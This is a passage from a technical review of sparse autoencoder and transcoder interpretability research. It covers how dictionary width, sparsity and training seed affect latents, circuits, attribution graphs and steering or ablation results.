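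The two-latent example shows why absorption lowers the loss, but training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data in which some features occur only with others. None of the SAEs recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged the features as the theory predicts. Few latents matched a true feature, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

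### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out how much of a wider dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths that double from 768 to 98,304 latents. They took a latent from a wider SAE, added its contribution to a narrower SAE's reconstruction and checked whether the error went down.

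If the error falls, the latent supplies something the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the narrower SAE already represents the same information, adding the latent counts that information twice and raises the error, and they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, an exact reconstruction of $(2, 0)$ would become $(4, 0)$. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent of the narrower SAE, using the thresholds given earlier (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope).

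Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 percent) fell below the threshold and so counted as novel relative to the smallest SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. The second-smallest SAE has an error 18 percent lower than the smallest one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. Bussmann and colleagues, citing this work, put the novel share at one third when the width doubles, which suggests that the share varies between pairs of SAEs.

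One of the novel latents is active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE has no close match for it, as its nearest latents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where the latent is active, compared with 0.48 on other inputs.

Reconstruction latents from the wider SAE have to replace their counterparts in the narrower one, not be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced L0, as expected if the wider SAE describes the same content with fewer active latents. Their effect on the reconstruction error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report an average improvement in the main text but write in the appendix that swaps generally made the error worse. Both could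 be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot. They could move gradually from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by inserting the novel latents and then swapping the rest. The method also worked between Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16 and 32 thousand latents.

Stitching is evidence against the premise that a dictionary is complete, since the narrower SAE in each pair lacked something that the wider one had. It can't prove that every dictionary is incomplete, because it can only find gaps by comparing a dictionary with a wider one. The smallest SAE is also an extreme case, since it has no more latents than GPT-2 small's residual stream has dimensions.

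### Decomposing the decoder vectors

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents of the narrower SAE at once. They looked more like combinations, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes, than the results of splitting, which turns one latent into many. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It describes each decoder vector as a sum of a few meta-latents.

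The meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents for each vector. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues and activities. The meta-latent for R is consistent with absorption, in which a latent for the word "rugby" can take over the information about its first letter. The Einstein latent likewise decomposed into meta-latents that include one for words starting with a capital E.

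The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors. The remaining 45 percent could include whatever distinguishes rugby from rowing, so the meta-latents describe a latent incompletely, but they are still informative. GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent's own description from five. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, while guessing would be right for about 20 percent.

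The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's decoder vector with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the decoder vectors almost as well. Many latents in the wide dictionary are therefore, to a first approximation, combinations of latents from a narrow one, which weakens the premise that latents are atomic.

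The two experiments make it hard to single out any width as the right one, because narrow dictionaries omit things and wide ones contain composites. They don't test whether training with different seeds produces the same dictionary at a given width. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose one for the task at hand. No width was consistently best on their own benchmarks. When they predicted properties of text from a single latent, the effect of width differed across eight datasets. They also ablated the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. Scores on this test tended to fall as width increased, though not steadily.

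### What changes across the public suites

Chanin and colleagues measured gaps for initial letters, where the right answer is known. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works for any latent that is active often enough. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. For a latent about watermelons, the new passages would mention watermelons in other settings. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that also activate it. GPT-4.1-mini is given only the example passages, so a bad label for the latent can't lower the score.

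In Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65 thousand and between 0.85 and 0.87 at a width of one million. On average, latents therefore missed about one similar passage in fourteen at the smaller width and one in seven at the larger. Tian and colleagues found the same decline after controlling for how often latents are active.

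The comparison excludes latents that were active too rarely in 2 million tokens or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51 percent of the latents at a width of 65 thousand and 79 percent at a width of a million. The averages therefore describe relatively common and simple latents, and don't show how the rest of the wide dictionary behaves.

Some latents with good labels also fail to respond to many new passages, which the averages don't show. In the canonical dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been similar enough to be a fair test. When human judges compared passages that had failed to activate well-labelled latents with the original examples, they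 rated 79 percent as indistinguishable, almost the same as the 83 percent for real examples.

Label scores are less likely to show these changes. McDougall and colleagues compared SAEs of several widths and sparsities for Gemma 3 1B and found that wider SAEs and those with a higher L0 reconstructed activations better, but neither width nor L0 significantly affected interpretability. There is another reason for caution about such scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

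In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) examined splitting at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. From a dictionary with 32 thousand latents, they chose one that was active on historical events harmful to humanity. They then collected the latents closest to it by decoder cosine similarity, including 24 from a dictionary with 128 thousand latents. These neighbours formed groups with themes such as wars, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. The wider dictionary also had a latent that was active only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower dictionaries was about historical movements in general.

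He and colleagues conclude that wider SAEs learn entirely new features and don't merely combine existing ones. The Brexit latent is weak evidence for this, because it might equally be a fragment of the latent for historical movements. We could test this by stitching the Brexit latent into the narrower dictionary. If that reduced the error on passages about Brexit, the latent would count as novel in Leask and colleagues' sense.

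Both Llama Scope dictionaries use about 50 active latents per token, so the average latent in the wider one is active a quarter as often. The reported frequency of a concept's latent therefore partly reflects the width of the dictionary.

### Sparsity as a second choice

Developers usually present L0 as a trade-off, in which more active latents give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong latents. They generated synthetic activations from five features, with two present on average, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. In a version where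 the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents acquired a negative component of it.

Many concepts in language are negatively correlated. For example, Harry Potter rarely comes up in French poetry, so if an SAE's L0 is too low, its latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error, because an SAE that cannot use enough latents does better if each one also includes some of the features that tend to occur with its main one. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs that could use only five latents at a time. The SAE with the true features as its dictionary had an error of 4.88, and the one that had learned mixed latents had an error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct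 dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training moves away from it. On a plot of error against L0, the standard way to compare SAE methods, the correct dictionary would thus look worse than the mixed one.

Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. SAEs that started training with a high L0 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started low did not fully recover. A related distortion, called hedging, occurs when a dictionary is too narrow and its latents mix correlated features, so width and L0 can cause similar damage.

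The true features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the L0 at which the decoder vectors are least similar, since latents that share mixed-in components point in more similar directions. On Gemma 2 2B, this was also the L0 at which a few latents best predicted known properties of text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

That conclusion assumes that a language model, like the toy data, has a fixed set of features and therefore a true L0. Even if there is no true L0, the method may still find a useful setting. One value may not suit all layers. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents for initial letters at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results also varied by letter. On this one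 task, Google's rule of choosing the L0 nearest 100 looks better for later layers than for earlier ones.

Sparsity also changes the kind of mistake a latent makes. At low L0, the latents for initial letters were seldom active on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 they were active on more of both. Tian and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity rose with L0 at a fixed width. Someone who wants to catch every instance of a concept thus has a reason to choose a higher L0, though this lowers precision somewhat and, for TopK SAEs, agreement between seeds. This matters for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that cover every layer, because McDougall and colleagues trained those with target L0s of only 10 and 100.

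### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of increasing widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width, and add up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2 + \text{auxiliary terms}$$

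Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. The early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so they tend to become general, and the later latents add detail.

The "lion" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only latent 1, for initial L, and the "lion" latent comes later. If latent 1 is active on "lion", the inner reconstruction is $(1, 0)$ and its squared error is 1. If latent 1 is inactive, the inner reconstruction is $(0, 0)$ and the error is 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the inner error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so for any positive $\lambda$.

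Bussmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature occurs only with its more general parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent was inactive whenever one of the specific latents was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent stayed active and the decoder vectors closely matched the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 had much less absorption than ordinary ones and fewer signs of composite latents, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that *SAEBench* results also show less splitting, but finds that the method does not fully solve these problems.

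Work from 2026 is more critical but not conclusive. *C²R* (2026) objects that Matryoshka training sacrifices reconstruction and lacks a clear theoretical explanation, and proposes a penalty on redundant activations instead. *HiPACE* (2026) supplies part of a theory, which assumes that the first latent aligns with the general concept. The loss doesn't guarantee this without further assumptions about the data or training. If the latent does align, the SAE uses a specific latent only when doing so reduces squared error by more than the sparsity penalty, so a strong penalty would keep the general latent and drop the specific one.

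Tian and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and found that average sensitivity fell as width increased in all of them, including Matryoshka SAEs. Protecting the general latents evidently doesn't prevent the specific ones from missing passages similar to those that activate them.

McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but they list whether it helps with splitting among the open problems that the suite might help to solve. Comparing the suite with the original Gemma Scope would not isolate the effect of Matryoshka training, because the two differ in language model, training text and sparsity penalty. The choice of nested widths can also alter the latents. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* uses narrower inner dictionaries than Bussmann and colleagues used, with larger steps between them, to make the most frequent features easier to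 study.

### Why width and seed are different problems

Suppose a paper describes a latent from a dictionary with 16 thousand latents, and another dictionary for the same layer has no close match. If the second dictionary has the same width but was trained with a different seed, it may cover the same space with different directions, as in the previous section's three-dimensional example. A combination of its latents may then represent what the missing latent represents.

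A latent may have no counterpart in a narrower dictionary. The "make sure" latent had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest GPT-2 dictionary, and the larger error on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active suggests that combinations of those 768 latents did not make up for its absence. The absence of a concept from a narrow dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the language model does not represent it.

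A wider dictionary may lack a single latent for a general concept, but the information is probably still there, since wider dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better. Several more specific latents may together cover the original latent's examples. If a specific latent has absorbed part of the concept, its examples need to be added back to those of the general latent, as with "short" and the latent for words that start with S. A search by decoder cosine alone could miss the "short" latent, which had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for initial S.

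The distinction isn't strict, because SAEs trained from different seeds can also learn different rare concepts. The latent for Supreme Court citations, for example, had no real counterpart in a second run. SAEs of different widths normally start from different weights too, and data from Leask and colleagues allow a rough check on how much this matters. Between SAEs of the same width, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, while only 57 percent of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 had one in the dictionary of 768. Most of the mismatch between those two dictionaries therefore comes from the width.

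## Circuits stated in terms of latents

A single latent can indicate that a model represents something, but not how the model uses it. To explain a behaviour, researchers trace a circuit, which records the latents active on a prompt, how strongly each affects the others, and how they lead to the output. A circuit can have dozens of latents and hundreds of connections, and using a different dictionary could change any of them.

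### From a behaviour to a graph

Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are often polysemantic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from latents instead. They trained and released SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each latent, they asked how much $m$ would change on the first sentence if the latent took the value it has on the second. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they started from a linear estimate:

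$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f} \times (f_{\text{teachers}} - f_{\text{teacher}})$$

If a latent for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 2. Estimates made this way were too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations.

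They also gave the SAE's reconstruction error its own node at each site and token, since the errors made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations. They kept every node whose effect exceeded a threshold, and selected the edges between nodes in a similar way. To check a circuit $C$, they held all other nodes at their average values and calculated its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

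Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average, so a circuit that accounts for the whole behaviour scores 1. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison somewhat favours latents, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, so these circuits depend partly on nodes that nobody can label.

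The result also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the threshold with a learned on-off mask over the latents and reports much better circuits. Two groups using the same dictionary could therefore publish different sets of latents for the same behaviour.

### Which statements name latents

Marks and colleagues closely examined one circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They set a high threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of their findings depend more on particular latents than others do.

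| Statement | Does it name latents? | How to test it with another dictionary, or none |
|---|---|---|
| These 86 nodes have a faithfulness of 0.21 | Yes, individually | Find a counterpart for every node and measure again |
| Some latents detect the subject's number and promote the matching verb form | Yes, as a group | Look for any latents with this role |
| Latents that detect the boundaries of clauses and phrases help to move the number to the end of the clause | Yes, as a group | Look for any latents with this role |
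| The circuit overlaps with the one for "The secretaries near the cars" | Yes, in counting the overlap | Trace both circuits again and count again |
| Circuits of latents are smaller than circuits of neurons | No particular ones | Repeat the comparison |
| The model carries the subject's number past the clause to the verb | No | Swap activations between singular and plural sentences |
| The model handles clauses and prepositional phrases in much the same way | No | Compare the effects of such swaps |

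The last two statements are the ones a linguist would care about, and they could be true even if no other dictionary contained any of the 86 nodes. This part of the account already has some outside support. Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for simpler kinds of agreement, which they note fits a 2021 study by Finlayson and colleagues that did not use SAEs.

Another of their experiments ablates particular latents but measures success by a classifier's predictions. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. From a circuit of 67 latents, they ablated 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as those promoting language associated with women. On biographies of men and women in both professions, this raised accuracy from 62 to 88 percent and lowered the classifier's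 agreement with the person's gender from 87 to 54 percent, close to chance. A second team could repeat the procedure with another dictionary and compare the accuracies without matching latents between the two.

### Attribution graphs on released transcoders

Many circuits now take the form of attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025. The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, whose active latents take the place of neurons. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear, as in the transcoder formula given earlier, but it can also pass through attention from one token to another. As Shi and colleagues explain, an error node at each token and layer supplies whatever the transcoders miss, so the replacement reproduces the original model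 exactly on that prompt. Poorer transcoders leave more of the computation in the error nodes, but the match remains exact.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a public library that computes the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on every other latent and on the scores of possible next tokens. Users can set latents to other values and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph of these effects. Anthropic has used the library to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

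The library uses Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Neuronpedia runs the same method in the browser, and its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the review.

The review's best-known example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In Gemma 2 2B, latents for Texas became active first, then latents that promote the answer "Austin". Shortcuts also led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

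"Texas" here names a group of latents. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) reduces a circuit for a similar prompt on the same model to 50 nodes in 7 groups. Grouping may make a finding less dependent on the dictionary, since a Texas group can remain even if another dictionary divides it into more latents. But someone has to decide which latents belong together, and a loose enough grouping could make almost any two circuits look alike.

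Lindsey and colleagues also describe cases in which the transcoder seems to have shaped the explanation. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show a kind of lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of numbers. The review attributes this difference to transcoder training preserving information but not geometry. For rhymes with "bent", the graphs contain latents for words ending in "-ent", but also for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". It is unclear whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split a single feature.

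Researchers at Goodfire used transcoders to revisit a GPT-2 circuit that an earlier study had described without them. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. The new graph had many latents that were active only for a narrow range of years, and one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The researchers noted that this result differed somewhat from the earlier account. The review attributes the narrow latents to how training rewards sparsity. A single graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The review suggests that graphs for many prompts together might give a more general view.

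### Graphs of different size for the same prompt

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. With single-layer transcoders, a concept that persists through ten layers may need a separate latent in each.

McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the abbreviation. The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents to reach any share of the total influence on the output. More generally, its graphs had fewer nodes and edges.

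The number of steps in a graph depends on more than the language model. A reader who sees the same concept at four successive layers can't tell from the graph whether the model computes it four times or computes it once and passes it on. The developer also affects the graph's size through pruning, which removes weak nodes after tracing. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

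A smaller graph could leave more of the computation in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues tested for this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than single-layer ones at the same sparsity, even with similar numbers of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic.

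The evidence on the direct linear path in skip transcoders is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that it made both kinds of graph more compact on their prompt. On GPT-2, the path improved reconstruction but usually lowered the replacement score, perhaps because it passes on errors from earlier layers. A transcoder that reconstructs better may therefore give a worse graph.

### Latents near the cutoff

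An attribution graph includes only the latents that are active on the prompt, but an intervention can change which latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have encoder values of 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00, so the code is $(3, 1.02, 0)$. If ablating a latent in the previous layer lowers the second value by 0.03, the graph's prediction is $(3, 0.99, 0)$. But the third value is now the second largest, so the actual code is $(3, 0, 1)$.

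Li defines a latent's margin as its distance from the point where it would enter or leave the selection. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs at successive layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed the selection in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the code. Reducing a latent by a tenth changed the selection in only 19 to 25 percent of cases.

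With ReLU SAEs, a latent crossed zero in 69 percent of cases, but such latents accounted for only 5 percent of the change because a ReLU latent starts from zero and grows gradually. Li did not measure JumpReLU SAEs such as Gemma Scope's. Their latents also jump, from zero to the threshold, so the same problem could arise, though probably in a different form because one latent becoming active doesn't force another to become inactive.

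Li's remedy is to add the predicted change to all the encoder values, including those of inactive latents, and then reapply the TopK rule. On the public pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.74 to 0.12, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

Yet the improved codes predicted the model's behavior less accurately. When Li inserted them into the model on a subject–verb agreement task, the average error in the model's preference between verb forms was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph's codes and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

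The reconstruction error explains this. Across the public TopK pairs, the latents that entered and left changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed. In the unmodified model, the reconstruction error shifts to cancel the excess, but Li's test held the error at its old value. Much of the turnover among latents near the cutoff therefore seems to be a change in the SAE's description and not in the model's computation, at least on this task.

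Leaving out the reconstruction error makes predictions even worse over two steps. Li predicted the codes two layers later by passing only the decoded change in the middle layer's latents to the next block. The median error was at least 0.88, compared with 0.05 when the prediction stayed in the residual stream until the last layer. So tracing a long circuit through labelled latents alone could lose most of the effect.

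### Moving a graph from one seed to another

The cutoff also matters when two groups trace the same behaviour with dictionaries from different seeds. Li tested this with the six Pythia-70M runs that had different starting weights. Each run has TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4, with 16,384 latents, 32 active at a time. For each run, Li computed a matrix $W$ of the edges from every latent at layer 3 to every latent at layer 4.

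A graph can transfer between seeds without any one-to-one matching. Suppose the matrix $M$ writes each layer 3 decoder vector of dictionary A as a combination of B's decoder vectors, and $N$ does the same for the encoder vectors at layer 4. If both descriptions are exact, Li proves that

$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M$$

The three-axis example from the section on seeds shows what this does to a single node. Dictionary A's first latent is the axis $(1,0,0)$, and in terms of dictionary B it is

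$$(1,0,0) = -\tfrac13 b_1 + \tfrac23 b_2 + \tfrac23 b_3$$

Suppose a latent in the next layer responds only to this axis, with a strength of 3. Graph A has one edge of 3, while graph B has edges of −1, 2 and 2 from its three latents. The sum of B's edges, weighted by −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, is also 3. Both graphs therefore represent the same effect, but A does so with one node and one edge, while B uses three of each.

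However, an SAE can't use the negative weight. If the activation is $(1,0,0)$ and B's encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are active at 2/3 each and $b_1$ is inactive. The visible edges then contribute 8/3 instead of 3, and the missing 1/3 goes to the error node. With TopK and $k = 1$, B keeps only one of the two active latents. They are tied, so a trace of the second or third feature in the activation determines which one B keeps. The contribution falls to 4/3, and the latent that would supply the other 4/3 is just below the cutoff.

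Li ran a similar test on real dictionaries, allowing combinations of up to 32 latents with no negative weights. Only 20 percent of the decoder vectors matched a single vector from the other seed with a cosine of at least 0.9. Another 51 percent needed a combination to reach that threshold, and 29 percent could not reach it even then. Among encoder vectors, 76 percent fell short of the same threshold.

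The graph reconstruction score measures how much of graph A the transfer recovers:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\lVert W_A - \hat{W}_A \rVert^2}{\lVert W_A \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_A$ is the transferred graph. A perfect score is 1, and an empty graph scores 0. Li added up both squared sums over 1,024 token positions before dividing, then averaged over the 30 ordered pairs of seeds.

| Part of graph A to recover | Latents allowed from B | One-to-one matching | Sparse combinations |
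|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Edges between A's active latents | All | Not reported | 0.85 |
| Edges between A's active latents | Only B's active ones | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Combinations of latents recover far more of the whole graph than one-to-one matching. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different seeds lie in similar subspaces. Some of the 0.57 score is due to the method's flexibility, since combinations still scored 0.13 when Li randomly rotated the second dictionary. The score is higher for active latents, probably because frequently active latents are also more reproducible.

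The last row most closely matches a comparison of two published attribution graphs, because each graph shows only its own active latents. In that row, combinations have a much smaller advantage and still miss more than half of graph A.

The score drops from 0.85 to 0.47 mainly because of a difference in selection. Some of the B latents needed to rebuild an edge are inactive on that token, and many of them only just missed the cutoff. When Li added back the tenth of B's inactive latents closest to the cutoff, the score recovered 73 percent of the drop, which would bring it to about 0.75. Adding back a random tenth recovered only 11 percent. A shared starting point doesn't solve the problem, because the two runs that differed only in data order showed almost as large a drop, 0.34 instead of 0.38.

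These figures come from two layers of a very small model. Li's SAEs were also trained on only 200 million activations, far fewer than Gemma Scope's, and the share of latents with a close counterpart was still rising with further training. Better-trained SAEs might transfer more of the graph. The score also compares only edge strengths, so a person might still reach the same explanation of the behaviour from two graphs with a score of 0.47, especially after grouping the latents. Li did not test this.

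### Circuits traced a second time

No published study appears to have retraced a named circuit on the same model with a dictionary trained from another seed. The closest is a small check in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), which studies how Gemma 2 2B recalls facts that change from year to year. The paper mainly uses transcoders, but for a single question, about the winner of a German basketball league in 2022 and 2024, it also traces the circuit with SAEs and Marks and colleagues' method.

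The SAE and transcoder circuits had largely overlapping latents for time in the higher layers. But the SAE circuit lacked nodes in lower layers, including layers 4 to 7, where the transcoder circuit had latents for time in general and for particular years. The researchers describe this comparison as limited. The two circuits differed in both the kind of dictionary and the tracing method, so either difference could explain the missing nodes.

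Replications on other models are more common. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces how models write, read and manage stored information, first in Qwen 3 and then in Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2's transcoders. The researchers selected new latents for each model. In the 1B Gemma model, the circuit for managing memory had a clear causal effect (0.27), while those for writing and reading had almost none (0.06 and 0.05). In the 4B model, the effects for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. As in Qwen, the circuit for managing memory therefore appeared at a smaller model size than the other two. The replication supports this finding about order, which isn't stated in terms of particular latents, but it doesn't test whether a second dictionary for Qwen would give the same circuits.

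Lindsey and colleagues report that groups using new transcoders on other models have reproduced many of the original findings about attribution graphs. If a similar mechanism appears in several models, it is less likely to be an artefact of one dictionary. But if researchers don't find it in another model, the result is hard to interpret, because the models themselves might differ.

Gemma Scope 2 may already make a direct test possible, because the extra seeds mentioned earlier include cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models. Researchers could trace the same prompt with each seed's transcoder and compare both the edges and the resulting explanations. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the seeds all started from the same trained single-layer models.

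## Steering and ablation with a matched latent

A claim about one latent is easier to check in a new dictionary than a claim about a circuit, which transfers only if many latents do. If ablating the original latent removes a behaviour, ablating its match should remove it too. If adding the original latent's direction produces a behaviour, adding the match's direction should do the same. As the refusal example showed, a match with the same direction as the original can pass the steering test but fail the ablation test, because ablation also depends on when each latent is active.

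### What each intervention takes from the dictionary

Suppose latents A and B come from two dictionaries and have identical decoder vectors. On a text of three tokens, A has activations of 4, 0 and 2, while B has 0, 3 and 2. Ablating A changes the first and third tokens, and ablating B changes the second and third, so the two ablations make the same change only at the third token. But adding five times the decoder vector to every token gives the same result for both latents.

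Some kinds of steering involve the encoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, hold a latent at a fixed value. Holding A at 10 adds 6, 10 and 8 units of the decoder vector to the three tokens, while holding B at 10 adds 10, 7 and 8. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, add the decoder vector but scale it by the latent's highest activation on Neuronpedia, so two latents with the same direction can get different strengths. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replace the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which introduces the dictionary's reconstruction error. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this error by adding the decoder vectors of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope latents directly to the activation. This is the cleanest of the four methods for comparing dictionaries, since only the direction and the chosen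 strength matter.

### Ablating a latent and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether ablation transfers between seeds. It uses two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and carry a vector for each patch through twelve layers, much as a language model does for tokens. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine similarity to pair each sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

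For each pair, Li ablated the first latent, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output vectors. Li then ablated the match instead, with the activations that its own SAE computed, and recorded the change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over 500 images that Li held out of SAE training. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A match that produces the right change at half strength has an error of exactly 0.25 and barely passes, while one that changes nothing has an error of 1.

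| Setting | Width | Active latents per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

All the pairs that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, so a strong match seems to be necessary, but it is not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed, and in the other two settings 21 and 11 percent of them did. The pass rate at layer 6 is low whether the bound is 0.1 (7.5 percent) or 0.5 (16 percent).

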